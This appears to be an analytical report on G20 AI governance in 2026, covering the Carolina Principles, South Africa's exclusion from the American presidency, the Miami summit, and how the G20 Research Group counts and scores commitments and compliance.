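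Musk told the ministers that EU technology policy "inhibits progress". Huang advised governments to "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm", and said that companies should take responsibility for developing the technology safely. By September, however, the risk of a model attacking outside systems had become actual harm, so it qualified for regulation even by Huang's test.

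The executives probably changed little in the text. If Kratsios was right that China had signed on the first afternoon, officials must have settled the principles before Huang and Altman took the stage. Their companies could still have made their interests known to the drafters earlier by other routes. Geo News observes that American goals at the meeting largely matched those of the biggest AI companies, which want fewer rules or a part in writing them.

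Ministers affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through free competition, a claim that fits the industry's view especially well. Customers can judge whether a model writes good code, but they are badly placed to judge whether it would help a stranger attack a power grid, and the victims of such an attack may never have been customers.

Ministers left each country to decide whether AI companies may train on copyrighted material, so the companies did not get everything they wanted. According to the Global Times commentary, Lutnick had argued at the meeting that they should be free to do so under the American doctrine of fair use.

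### Lutnick's account of the negotiation

Lutnick said that getting everyone to agree took "an enormous amount of work". According to IANS, he described politics as the main obstacle, saying that "people sometimes like to stay out of consensus to make a point". At Chapel Hill, he said, members dealt with the topics under discussion instead of having "someone standing outside just so they can make a point".

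He did not say which governments had objected, or to what, so his account does little to explain how the text changed. His account also fairly describes his own government's conduct in Johannesburg. The U.S. Department of Commerce called the result "a historic moment of unity", although the host had excluded a member.

Lutnick also said that "all 20 countries" had agreed. Without South Africa, that number is correct only if the European Union and the African Union count as countries. The ministers were more careful and called themselves the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", much as the leaders in South Africa had called themselves those "who gathered in Johannesburg". In both cases the drafters avoided claiming to speak for the missing member.

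### A lighter norm or an empty one

Bloomberg called the agreement a win for the Trump administration and Silicon Valley. On this reading, the United States persuaded nearly all the large economies to accept that governments should regulate AI lightly. The principles support this reading, since several would have governments justify new rules or reduce burdens, and none addresses whether a powerful technology has too few rules. Stan argues that governments use G20 wording as a reference point when they act at home, and American negotiators could also quote it in trade talks. The principles would gain authority if the leaders adopted them in Miami.

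Members may instead have signed because the texts oblige nobody to change anything. The EU's conduct fits this explanation better. A week earlier, it had questioned more than 30 companies under a broad AI law, and it did not withdraw the questions. China accepted a text without the UN role it had asked for, but kept its position. Ministers also wrote that governments should apply the principles "in a flexible manner".

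But if governments had nothing to lose by agreeing to the wording, the United States should have got its ban on new regulators as well. The ban's absence suggests that some governments cared enough about the wording to refuse. Alternatively, American officials may not have pushed hard for it. The administration was still debating a regulator of its own, and a G20 text against such bodies could have embarrassed whichever side won that debate. Without the drafts, nobody outside the talks can say which happened.

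The EU is also a poor test of whether the principles will spread lighter regulation, because it had legislated before they existed. It postponed its rules on high-risk AI in July, but that was before the meeting. Better evidence would be a country that narrowed a draft AI law and cited the Carolina Principles as a reason. No such case appears to have come up in the three months since the meeting.

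For now, the signatures are better explained by the texts' lack of obligations, though the United States may still obtain the lighter norm if other governments choose to use the wording. The principles have not even kept Washington from seeking more oversight of its own companies. Four weeks after Chapel Hill, the White House announced its voluntary accord with the AI industry. Both that accord and the EU's much stricter law are compatible with the Carolina Principles.

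## South Africa's exclusion and the Miami summit

South Africa took no part in negotiating the Carolina Principles, because the United States had decided nine months earlier not to invite it to any G20 meeting in 2026. Some members objected, one publicly, but none appears to have stayed away for that reason. Ministers adopted texts on AI without South Africa, and the leaders may do the same in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

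### From one summit to a whole year

President Trump announced the exclusion on 26 November 2025, three days after the Johannesburg summit closed. In his post, reproduced as *Statement by US President Donald Trump on Truth Social* (2025), he repeated his baseless claim of a genocide against white South Africans. He also complained that South Africa had refused to hand over the presidency to a senior American embassy official "who attended the Closing Ceremony". Fortune (2025) quotes a South African statement that the United States "was not present at the summit".

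Trump's post dealt only with the invitation to Miami. A week later, his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, extended the exclusion to the whole year, writing in *America Welcomes a New G20* (Rubio, 2025) that the United States would not invite the South African government to take part "during our presidency". This was a much heavier penalty, because a president who misses a summit can still influence the declaration through a sherpa. South Africa's sherpa had no place at the first meeting, in Washington on 15 and 16 December 2025, or at the drafting sessions that followed. Its finance minister had no place at the G20 finance ministers' meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September, and its technology officials had none at Chapel Hill.

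Rubio gave more reasons than Trump had. He blamed the governing African National Congress for redistribution, racial quotas and corruption, and criticised its relations with Iran and Hamas sympathisers. He also accused South Africa, without giving examples, of ignoring American objections to G20 texts, blocking American contributions and "doxing" American negotiators (publishing their personal details). South Africa did adopt the Johannesburg declaration over a written American objection, but American officials had already withdrawn from the talks. Imray adds another grievance, South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice.

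Rubio's economic argument was that South Africa is no longer among the 20 largest industrialised economies. But the G20 has never admitted countries strictly by size. Argentina is also outside the top 20, and Washington did not question its seat.

### Poland's "rightful place"

In the same statement, Rubio announced that Poland would join the American G20 "to assume its rightful place". In September 2025, two months before he excluded South Africa, Trump had already invited Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, to Miami in an unspecified capacity, according to Mining Weekly (2025). Poland would therefore probably have come in any case, though many newspapers described the change as a swap.

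Notes from Poland (2025) reports that Poland had been campaigning for a seat since its economy passed $1 trillion and became the world's 20th largest. By that measure, the Netherlands has a slightly better claim and Spain a much better one, but neither is a member.

When Rubio made his announcement, it was unclear whether Washington wanted Poland as a member or a guest, according to TimesLIVE's *Rubio suggests Poland take SA's spot during America's G20 presidency* (2025). The US Treasury later described Poland as an invited guest country, along with the Netherlands, Qatar, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, in a footnote to the finance ministers' statement from Asheville (G20, 2026). *The Rules of Trump's G20 Depend on Who's Asking* (Averre, 2026) cites a European Parliament briefing saying that Poland has full guest participation at every level, and reports that the Trump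 administration wants to make it a permanent member.

Permanent membership would need the other members' agreement, as the African Union's admission did in 2023. South Africa would normally have a say, but it would have no chance to object if the leaders took up the question in Miami.

### Membership and attendance

The United States controls who attends because it sends the invitations, runs the venue and issues the visas. The summit will take place at Trump National Doral, a golf resort that the president's family owns. A South African minister who arrived uninvited would need a visa to enter the country and a pass to enter the resort. A 1947 treaty obliges the United States to let in delegates to UN meetings in New York, but no such treaty covers the G20. Imray reports that the State Department has also announced travel bans on officials it accuses of discriminating against white South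 Africans, though it has not announced specific cases.

The host has no power to end South Africa's membership on its own. Trump called the country unworthy of "Membership anywhere", but Rubio limited the exclusion to the American presidency and promised South Africa a seat once it changed its policies. South Africa's government replies that it is still a full member and will attend the next summit, in the United Kingdom. Channel Africa's *SA cannot be excluded from G20* attributes the stronger claim in its headline to a South African minister. That claim is probably right if it refers to membership, but South Africa was plainly excluded from meetings in 2026.

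In 2014 Australia concluded that a host had no right to turn Russia away. The United States has now taken the opposite view by excluding South Africa, and nobody could stop it. Future hosts can therefore cite a precedent for either position. The next two hosts are the United Kingdom in 2027 and South Korea in 2028, according to IISD (2025).

Membership is worth little without attendance in a group that has no votes, budget or permanent staff. South Africa kept the right to return without reapplying, but for a year it could not draft text, object to it or trade its consent for something it wanted.

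### Objections without a protest

Germany has criticised the exclusion most openly. In July its foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, said that leaving South Africa out would silence an important African voice, according to Haberler's *Almanya, Güney Afrika'nın Aralık ayındaki G20 Zirvesi'ne davet edilmemesini eleştirdi* (2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz went further at a conference in Berlin in October, saying that Africa naturally belonged at the table and that he was pressing for South Africa to be represented in Miami, according to dpa-AFX's *Merz pocht auf Südafrikas Teilnahme am G20-Gipfel* (2026). In the same speech, he said that Germany had proposed a "growth agenda" to the Americans for the summit.

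Other governments seem to have objected more quietly. The Russian newspaper Izvestia (2026) reported in August that most members opposed the exclusion and were trying to talk Trump out of it, because they feared it would damage the group's legitimacy and its work with the Global South. Izvestia has an interest in showing Washington isolated, but the report is believable. These governments would gain nothing from South Africa's absence, and some may want to be sure of their own invitations.

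In December 2025 South Africa said it was prepared to wait out the year and did not expect other countries to lobby for it, according to Nigeria's Guardian. Five days after Merz's speech, its ambassador in Washington, Roelf Meyer, told the Cape Town Press Club that his country had moved on. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that Meyer said South Africa would attend the B20, the G20's business forum, in Washington in November and was already talking to Britain about 2027. The B20 let South Africa keep up contacts with American companies without requiring the White House to reverse its decision.

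Neither China's objections at Asheville nor Vladimir Putin's expected absence from Miami in 2026 needs to be read as a protest over South Africa's exclusion. At Asheville, China refused to accept four paragraphs on wars and trade routes, economic imbalances and debt, so the finance ministers' text became a chair's statement. John Kirton of the G20 Research Group suggested that Chinese officials may have been leaving any concessions to Xi Jinping, who was about to meet Trump. Putin has not attended a G20 summit in person since 2019.

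Boycotting the Miami summit would have been a poor way for other governments to help South Africa. G20 members had just adopted a declaration in Johannesburg without the United States, the largest economy, so a government that stayed away from Miami would have lost its influence over the text and probably changed nothing else. It would also have angered the United States, which sets tariffs on its exports and, in some cases, guarantees its defence. Several governments acting together might have had more effect, but they would have needed an organiser, and South Africa, the obvious candidate, had announced that it would wait.

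Waiting made sense for South Africa too. Imray reports that the United States was phasing out its funding for the country's HIV programme, the largest in the world, and announced in November that it was suspending South Africa from its main trade programme for Africa. Campaigning for a summit seat could have made relations worse, and the exclusion was due to end with the American G20 presidency. But later hosts have now seen that a host can exclude a member with few consequences.

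### Who agreed at Chapel Hill

The drafters in Johannesburg and at Chapel Hill each dealt with a missing member in their opening words. The Johannesburg text begins "Leaders of the G20, who gathered in Johannesburg", and the Chapel Hill text begins "Ministers of the G20 who assembled". Read strictly, the comma in the Johannesburg text implies that all the G20 leaders gathered, while the Chapel Hill text, without a comma, refers only to the ministers who came. The drafters may not have intended this difference, but it makes the American wording slightly more accurate than the South African.

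| Text | Missing member | How officials described the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Johannesburg leaders' declaration, November 2025 | United States, by its own choice | An "overwhelming majority" of members present |
| Asheville finance statement, September 2026 | South Africa, not invited | "All G20 members present except China" |
| Chapel Hill innovation statement, September 2026 | South Africa, not invited | "All 20 countries" |

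SAIIA's *G20 Leaders' Declaration Adopted at South Africa Summit* (2025) attributes the description of Johannesburg to President Ramaphosa. The description was an unhelpful defence of the text, because a majority is less than a consensus.

The G20 Research Group has a public list of participants in Johannesburg that marks the heads of state and government, but the hosts of the Chapel Hill meeting do not appear to have published anything similar. Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026) mentions that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, met Chinese and Turkish officials there. Other accounts report that delegations from Brazil, Canada, the European Union, Italy, Japan and Russia attended. The British government published the G20 statement as one agreed by "the G20 ministers who met in North Carolina", which suggests that Britain took part. With the United States, that makes ten members.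 The main public evidence that the other ten attended, including India and the African Union, is Lutnick's remark to that effect, recorded by IANS, that "we had all 20 countries agree". Bloomberg's report in The Star that all G20 nations had endorsed the principles also relies on Lutnick.

The G20 has 21 members, so excluding South Africa leaves 20, which matches Lutnick's figure if he counted both regional unions as countries. He could also have counted Poland in South Africa's place and forgotten the African Union, or taken the number from the group's name. The difference matters for Africa because one African member accepted the texts if the African Union was at the meeting, and none did if it wasn't.

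Ministers adopted the Chapel Hill texts by consensus, as the G20 usually defines it. The American hosts used the same definition at Asheville, where they counted the agreement of "members present". A year earlier, the United States had insisted that a G20 text also needed the consent of a member that refused to attend. It has since adopted South Africa's position, though no American official seems to have acknowledged the change.

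The two absences differ, however, because American negotiators could have gone to Johannesburg and blocked the declaration, whereas South Africa could not have gone to Chapel Hill. If consensus requires only the agreement of the members present, and the host decides who may attend, a host can get consensus by excluding anyone who would object. There is no sign that the United States excluded South Africa for this purpose, and South Africa might have accepted the texts anyway, as China did. But because South Africa had no chance to refuse, it is fairer to say that the ministers at Chapel Hill agreed than that the G20 did.

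In the G20 statement, ministers nevertheless encouraged "all G20 members" to promote access to secure and trustworthy AI models. That includes South Africa, which had led the group's work on African access to AI the year before.

### A shorter agenda

Rubio promised four working groups, down from 15 in the sherpa track under South Africa, and three themes: less regulation, affordable energy and new technology. The sherpas also began cutting the leaders' text. Two delegates quoted in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) said American officials pressed to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender at a drafting session in Washington on 29 and 30 June. The delegates said the Americans wanted to focus on immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade".

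Both delegates spoke anonymously, and one was clearly angry with the hosts, so their account may make the American position look worse than it was. Their list does not include AI, even though technology is one of the three themes. The sherpas may have been waiting for the innovation ministers, who were not due to meet for another two months.

The technology theme has also changed its name. In December 2025 Rubio called it "pioneering new technologies and innovation". *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), Global Governance Media's collection of leaders' articles for the summit, calls it "supporting super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the phrase need not refer to systems that surpass humans. Xi titled his article in the collection "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance", keeping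 the older term and asking for something the Carolina Principles do not offer. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called his "Artificial intelligence, climate and the 2027 G20 agenda". Britain therefore seems likely to put AI on the agenda again, alongside climate, which the Americans left out.

### Who is expected in Miami

Trump said in November that all 20 leaders would attend. EconoTimes' *Trump Predicts Full Attendance at Florida G20 Summit* (2026) notes that the Anadolu news agency reported his statement but did not independently confirm each government's attendance. Two weeks later Trump no longer expected Putin to attend, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Putin Not Expected to Attend Miami G20* (2026). The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, will lead the Russian delegation (Волков, *Саммит G20 во Флориде 14-15 декабря 2026*, 2026). Putin was invited and met Trump in Shenzhen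 on 19 November, so he is evidently not avoiding Trump. Lavrov can block a text just as Putin could have. Xi told the Americans in September that he intended to attend.

Trump had long planned to reduce the number of extra participants, according to Mining Weekly. He now expects 14 or 15 leaders from outside the G20, roughly three times the limit of five guests that members agreed on in 2010. According to Averre, the countries invited include Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Qatar, Singapore, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and several in Europe. Most of these leaders will have little chance to speak at the summit, but Trump plans to host them for dinner at Mar-a-Lago, his resort in Palm Beach.

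Ukraine's embassy confirmed that the country, a guest at earlier summits, is not on the guest list, according to The News International's *Ukraine faces a new diplomatic setback ahead of G20 summit* (2026). Alex Bruesewitz, an adviser to Trump, said this was because Ukraine is not a member and Russia is. Averre points out that none of the other guests is a member either. Membership also fails to explain South Africa's exclusion, since it is a member and has no invitation. The guest list follows the host's preferences more closely than any membership rule.

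The heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the UN are also missing from the invitation list, according to *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026). Heads of international organisations usually attend and can lobby leaders in person, although they cannot block a text. A G20 member will therefore have to make any case for mentioning the UN's AI panel or dialogue.

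### What is known of an AI text

No draft of any leaders' statement on AI appears to be public. The radio journalist Ceballos (2026) reports in *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* that local experts think AI may be a major topic, which is reasonable but doesn't help much in predicting the wording. Ministers' existing agreements are a better guide, because sherpas usually build on them.

The Carolina Principles are the obvious AI text for leaders to take up at the Miami summit. Leaders could annex or endorse them, which would add their authority, or refer to them in weaker terms. They would also have to decide whether to reaffirm the 2019 AI Principles, as they did in Johannesburg, or only acknowledge them, as at Chapel Hill.

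In their statement from Asheville, the G20 finance ministers called AI a general-purpose technology and predicted that economies which embrace its "responsible development, adoption, and diffusion" would probably set the pace of growth. They welcomed investment in AI while recognising the need to address its risks, including those to the financial sector. They also said they were looking forward to a paper on responsible adoption of AI from the Financial Stability Board. China objected to four paragraphs of the statement, but none of them contained these passages, so the leaders could probably reuse them without much argument. Unlike the Carolina Principles, the passage on the Board's paper names a body with staff to do the work.

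In Asheville, one member's objections were enough to turn a joint text into a chair's statement. The hosts also face this risk in Miami, where any member attending could do the same.

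## What the records show about attendance and results

At Asheville, a member that attended blocked a joint text, while in Johannesburg the other members adopted one without the United States, which stayed away. Two cases are too few to show how absences generally affect results. The G20 Research Group has data on every leaders' summit since 2008, including how many leaders came, how many promises they made and whether their governments acted on them. In this data, summits with more absent leaders did not clearly produce fewer promises. Governments also score well on keeping their AI promises, but mostly for steps that were easy or already under way.

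### How the group counts promises

Analysts at the group count commitments. Under the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), a commitment must be a distinct, politically binding promise about the future that is precise enough to measure. It must also bind the members themselves.

Whether a sentence counts as a commitment depends largely on its verb. "Will", "commit", "pledge" and "seek" normally count. "Encourage", "promote" and "support" count in some contexts, while "welcome" and "note" do not. By these rules, the Johannesburg leaders made no commitment when they welcomed the AI for Africa Initiative or noted UNESCO's policy facility. South Africa's September promise on computing power would have counted if leaders had adopted it unchanged, but the weaker version they adopted starts with "We encourage" and is a borderline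 case.

A sentence usually counts as two commitments if it joins different actions with "and", but not if it joins them with "or". One example in the manual is a pledge to reduce dependence on imported energy through conservation and the development of alternative sources, which counts as two. A host can therefore raise the count by listing more actions, even small ones.

Kirton (2025), in *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit*, reports 195 commitments and rates 70 per cent of them as weak, because leaders largely promised to continue what their governments were already doing. The remaining 58 or so were strong. Ten of the 195 concerned the digital economy, the heading under which the group places AI, compared with 19 on development and 18 on crime and corruption.

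If leaders annex the Carolina Principles in Miami and analysts count them as promises, the next total could rise by two dozen without any government having promised much. The principles open with the tentative words "We aim to", but there is a precedent for counting such wording. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) assesses a promise from Rio that begins "We also aim to address the challenges of fertilizer shortages".

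Weak promises are not necessarily kept more often than strong ones. For the G7's 2025 summit, the manual gives interim compliance of 78 per cent with strong commitments and only 35 per cent with weak ones, and describes this as paradoxical. The 35 per cent appears to be a mistake, because the method includes halving the scores of weak commitments to penalise their lack of ambition, and this seems to be the halved score. The score before halving would be 70 per cent, which also fits the overall average of 75, so the real gap is probably eight points.

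### How scores become percentages

The group cannot check every promise, so it selects a few from each summit, such as 13 of the 174 made at Rio. Analysts look for relevant government action over roughly the following year and give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. They also give −1 to a government that does the opposite of what it promised. They then average the scores and convert the average *s* into a percentage:

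percentage = 100 × (*s* + 1) / 2

An average of +0.30, for example, becomes 65 per cent, which is not the share of promises that governments kept. A score of 50 per cent could mean that every member complied partly, or that half complied fully and the other half did nothing.

Two of the manual's scoring rules matter for AI. Analysts give a score of −1 when a thorough search finds no evidence of compliance, so a government that publishes little can look like one that does little. They also do not have to show that the summit caused an action, so a government that fulfils a promise by chance can still receive credit, although the manual elsewhere describes compliance as a deliberate effort.

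### The 2021 promise on AI

The *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) assessed compliance with the promise made in Rome to advance the G20 AI Principles with small firms in mind. The average compliance score was +0.45, or 73 per cent.

| Score | Members |
|---|---|
| +1 (full) | Argentina, Brazil, China, France, India, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States, European Union |
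| 0 (partial) | Australia, Canada, Germany, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Türkiye |
| −1 (none) | South Africa |

To get the full score of +1, a member had to take strong action on all five recommendations to governments in the second section of the principles, which cover research, digital infrastructure, rules, skills and international cooperation. Some of that action had to help small firms. Analysts did not test the first section, on safe, transparent and accountable AI, so a member could get +1 without doing anything to make AI safer, even though ministers had backed that section more firmly in 2019.

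The evidence behind the scores is uneven. China received +1 based on two items, a position paper on military AI and an official's pledge to help small firms enter fields such as the metaverse, blockchain and AI. Under the report's rules, strong action must go beyond a declaration of intentions, and these two items do not seem to cover all five recommendations.

The United States received +1 for four items:

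- a plan to fund research jointly with Canada
- a meeting of the AUKUS defence partnership with Australia and the United Kingdom
- a meeting of a task force on computing resources for researchers
- a joint statement with Singapore

None of the four descriptions mentions small firms or start-ups. Argentina's entry lists about 20 items, but they include a miniature satellite and a nanotechnology plant.

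Other members seem to have received too little credit. Canada had introduced a bill with new rules for AI, yet the analysts found strong action in only one of the five areas. They also found no action for small firms, although the first item in Canada's entry cites a government notice inviting small businesses to develop an AI decryption service. France got credit for a €17.9 million programme of AI projects, some involving small firms, that it funded with Germany. Germany's entry omits the programme and lists only a series of meetings in Cape Town.

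South Africa received −1 after a search of five government websites turned up nothing. The government may not have acted, or it may not have publicised what it did. A few such judgements change the average noticeably. The average would have fallen to 68 per cent if China and the United States had received 0, and risen to 75 per cent if South Africa had received 0.

The lead analyst, Alexander Ignatov, worked at a Russian state academy that was then the Toronto group's partner. He scored Russia himself and gave it only partial compliance, so there is no obvious sign that he favoured his own government.

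The effect of the Rome promise is also doubtful. The evidence for France includes the second phase of an AI strategy it had launched in 2018 and its work on the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed six months before the Rome summit. France would almost certainly have done both without the G20.

### Later scores on AI

The next AI promise that the group assessed was the leaders' pledge to promote international cooperation on AI and further discussions about governing it. Every member received +1 in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024). That score required one action for cooperation and one for the discussions, but a single action could count for both.

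That test was easy to pass in a year with so many meetings on AI. Argentina's evidence includes a seminar on AI and web accessibility, a regional conference it hosted, and a UN resolution that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024. Any other G20 country could have claimed credit for the same resolution. Governments had promised in Rome to implement something but in New Delhi mainly to talk, so the rise from 73 to 100 per cent doesn't show that they had become better at keeping promises on AI.

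G20 compliance is slightly higher for digital commitments than for commitments overall. Kirton (2026), in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*, reports 75 per cent compliance across 19 assessments of digital commitments, compared with 71 per cent for all subjects. Citing work by Mary Zelenova, he also lists AI among the features associated with higher compliance on digital matters. The digital figure does not appear to include the perfect score from New Delhi, since its latest assessments concern 2021.

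None of the 13 Rio promises that Wu and Kaur assessed was about AI. The closest was on the transparency of digital platforms, where members scored 79 per cent. *G7 France* gives an interim score of 75 per cent for a 2025 G7 promise on AI for small and medium-sized firms. The group has usually published its final report a few days before the next summit, so its final report on Johannesburg should come out shortly before leaders meet in Miami.

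### Attendance at 20 summits

Fourteen of 21 leaders (67 per cent) went to Johannesburg, the lowest share at any G20 summit. The average for the 19 earlier summits was above 90 per cent. Kirton lists Donald Trump and the leaders of Argentina, China, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia and Saudi Arabia as absent.

Kirton also writes that Johannesburg's 195 commitments were above the G20's average of 171, but that average is wrong. The rows of his table for 2008 to 2024 add up to 3,696 commitments, but the printed total is 3,248. The difference of 448 is exactly the number for Rome and Bali together, so the printed total probably omits those two summits. The correct average is about 195, the same as Johannesburg's count.

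The group's other tables differ in places from this one. Kirton's January 2026 table has a total of 3,656 commitments, mainly because it lists 155 for the 2015 Antalya summit instead of 198. *The Rio Summit's Solid Decision-Making Performance* (Kirton and Warren, 2024) gives 255 for Rome, where the summit table has 225. Two compliance scores in the summit table also do not match the percentages beside them. Osaka's +0.56 should be 78 per cent, not 74, and New Delhi's +0.90 should be 95 per cent, not 85.

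With those reservations, the summit table allows a simple comparison between summits with lower and higher attendance. The median is the middle value when the summits are ranked by number of commitments, and the compliance figures come from converting the printed scores with the formula.

| Share of leaders attending | Summits | Average commitments | Median commitments | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
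| 90% or less | 8 | 192 | 202 | 76% (without Johannesburg) |
| More than 90% | 12 | 197 | 164 | 71% |

The better-attended summits produced slightly more commitments on average than the others, but only because of Hamburg in 2017, where leaders made 529 commitments, almost twice as many as at any other summit. Without Hamburg, the average for the better-attended group drops from 197 to 166, well below that of the other group. Across all 20 summits, the correlation between attendance and commitments is about −0.1, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 or +1 means a perfect one.

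Compliance was five points higher after the summits with lower attendance. The gap narrows to four points with the printed percentages instead of the scores. It also depends heavily on the New Delhi summit, for which the group assessed only nine promises, including the easy one on AI.

### Why the comparison cannot show cause

Attendance varied too little before Johannesburg to show much about its effect on results. It ranged from 85 to 100 per cent, so at most three of the 20 leaders were missing from any summit. Johannesburg is the only summit where attendance was much lower, and it also differed from the others in many other ways.

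The agenda also changed over the years. Every leader attended the first three summits, during the financial crisis, but those summits produced an average of only 117 commitments each. In Washington in 2008, 57 of the 95 commitments were about financial regulation. Later hosts added health, gender equality, the environment and digital policy, which gave leaders more subjects to make commitments on. The early summits' full attendance and short lists are therefore not evidence that attendance reduced the number of commitments.

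Leaders may also stay away because they expect little from a summit. In that case, a weak text and low turnout would share a cause, rather than one causing the other. Absence may also follow successful preparation, since a leader can safely miss a summit if the sherpas have already settled everything that matters to that government.

An attendance percentage also combines very different kinds of absence. Seven leaders missed the Johannesburg summit, but only the United States boycotted it, and the other six governments could still object to the text.

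The manual has a finer scale for attendance. A member gets +1 if its leader attends the next summit, 0 if a prime minister or vice-president goes instead, and −1 if it sends someone more junior or nobody. For New Delhi, China would get 0 for sending its premier and Russia −1 for sending its foreign minister, although both governments negotiated hard over the text. The United States would get −1 for Johannesburg, which it boycotted. South Africa would get −1 for Miami, even though its president has not been invited.

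Drafts offer slightly better evidence, because they allow a comparison within one summit. Kirton counted 136 commitments in the second draft of the Johannesburg declaration, which negotiators produced after 16 October, and 195 in the final version. Between the two, on 15 November, the United States withdrew from the last drafting round. Kirton (2025), in *Prospects for the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit*, had reported Keith Gottschalk's prediction that delegations would agree on significantly more without Trump. The 59 extra commitments fit that prediction, but drafts typically grow during negotiations anyway, and negotiators could have added the commitments before the withdrawal. Attributing them to the American absence would require the drafts from just before and just after the withdrawal, and a record of who had objected to what.

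Some effects of absence don't appear in the counts. Kirton rated private discussion among the leaders in Johannesburg as small. South Africa streamed the first session live, and so many stand-ins and guests gave speeches that it resembled the opening of the UN General Assembly. The absent leaders only partly explain the lack of private discussion, since South Africa chose to stream the session and chose the guests. Still, leaders need real conversation more than set speeches if they are to settle something their officials could not, such as a limit on frontier AI.

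### Attending and then not complying

The Rio results show that a leader's attendance does little to ensure compliance. President Biden went to Rio, yet the United States had the lowest score of any member, at −0.46, or 27 per cent. It complied fully with two of the 13 promises, on clean energy supply chains and fertiliser shortages, and partly with three. It scored −1 on the other eight. Trump was president for most of the period that Wu and Kaur covered, so the score mainly reflects what a new government did with its predecessor's promises.

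Argentina and Russia both scored 42 per cent, although Javier Milei attended and Vladimir Putin did not. Brazil, the host, and the European Union scored highest, at 92 per cent. Hosts choose the agenda, so Brazil may have done well partly because it asked for promises it already meant to keep.

Kirton takes some comfort from the overall compliance average of 70 per cent, close to the G20's usual 71, because other members could make up for the United States. That may be true of promises to which every country contributes a little, but it is much less likely for frontier AI. The average gives the United States the same weight as Argentina, so if leaders agreed on testing models before release and every member except the United States complied, the score would be about 95 per cent, while many of the most capable models would go untested.

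The manual suggests multiplying each country's score by the size of its economy to estimate impact. That would help, but for AI a better weight would be each country's share of computing power or leading developers. Even then, the result would depend on the quality of the scores, and the 2021 study gave the United States full marks for a few meetings and statements.

Kirton's subject tables are also relevant to the shorter American agenda for Miami. He concludes that subjects with more commitments tend to have higher compliance, and cites macroeconomic policy, which has the most commitments (530) and the highest compliance (81 per cent). But compliance is only 68 per cent for development, which has 415 commitments, and 67 per cent for trade, which has 213. Governments probably make many commitments on macroeconomic policy because they intend to act on it anyway, so cutting the agenda might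 not lower compliance.

### Withdrawal and suspension

Withdrawals and suspensions are better defined, and so easier to study quantitatively, in organisations with legal membership. A government that leaves normally gives notice, and its rights end on a known date. Other members usually suspend a government by a formal decision under a written rule. Researchers can compare budgets, votes or policies before and after these dates.

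A dataset of withdrawals and suspensions would miss both recent disputes in the G20, because the United States never gave up its membership and the other members never suspended South Africa. Russia's suspension from the G8 in 2014 is a closer match, but the G8, like the G20, had no founding treaty.

Estimates of what a country loses by leaving a treaty organisation would apply only in small part to the G20, because G20 members pay no dues and have no legal obligations that would lapse. The loss of influence over drafts is similar in both, but it is much harder to measure in the G20, which does not routinely publish its drafts or members' objections to them.

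## Proposals for where AI safety should be negotiated

None of the G20's AI promises limits what a frontier developer may do. Researchers who want such limits disagree about who should negotiate them. Some would strengthen the G20 or the UN. Others would start with the countries whose companies build frontier AI, or with the United States and China alone. Some would leave the technical work to testing institutes and scientists.

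### A permanent committee in the G20

*Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach, 2020) proposed a standing G20 body for AI. The paper was written for the T20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20. The committee would have a charter and co-chairs who rotate every year, and its members would include heads of government and people from outside government. It would track AI threats, issue early warnings and prepare plans for a crisis. It would have no enforcement powers and would not write rules, but it could identify conflicts and gaps in existing rules and help prepare treaties.

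A charter that listed the members would also prevent a host from dropping South Africa for a year, a problem nobody was discussing in 2020. But creating the committee would require money and the consent of every G20 member, and most members told the South African review that they liked the group's informality.

Jelinek and colleagues expected resistance from large powers afraid of losing influence and from business groups that wanted to keep their informal access to the G20. They replied that middle powers have a strong interest in such a committee, and that the G20 could begin with a voluntary forum that requires no reform. This is a good way to start, because middle powers could run a forum without the United States, much as they adopted a declaration without it in Johannesburg. But an early-warning system without the United States would be much weaker, because its members would know little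 about American models before their release.

Later proposals for the G20 are based more on who is represented. *Why the G20 Should Lead Multilateral Reform for Inclusive Responsible AI Governance* (Ahmed, Tobing and Soliman, 2023) argues for a G20 role on behalf of the Global South, where AI could let countries skip stages of development but could do considerable harm if used carelessly. New America's *Bridging the AI Governance Divide* (2024) asks the G20 to narrow the gap between countries that influence AI governance and those that do not. Alden, a professor at the London School of Economics, noted before the Johannesburg summit that the G7's code of conduct faced criticism as "club governance", which can exclude too many countries and prompt others to form rival bodies. The G20 has more members than the G7, but most countries still have no seat of their own.

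### Putting the UN at the centre

The UN's advisory body on AI published its plan in September 2024. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* (Gerundino, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as seven recommendations for a global, inclusive and distributed system. UN members have since created the scientific panel and the global dialogue that the body asked for. Both would reduce risk indirectly. Governments that have read the same evidence are more likely to recognise the same dangers, and governments with few experts get an assessment they could not have produced themselves. The advisory body did not recommend an agency with inspectors, though it thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious.

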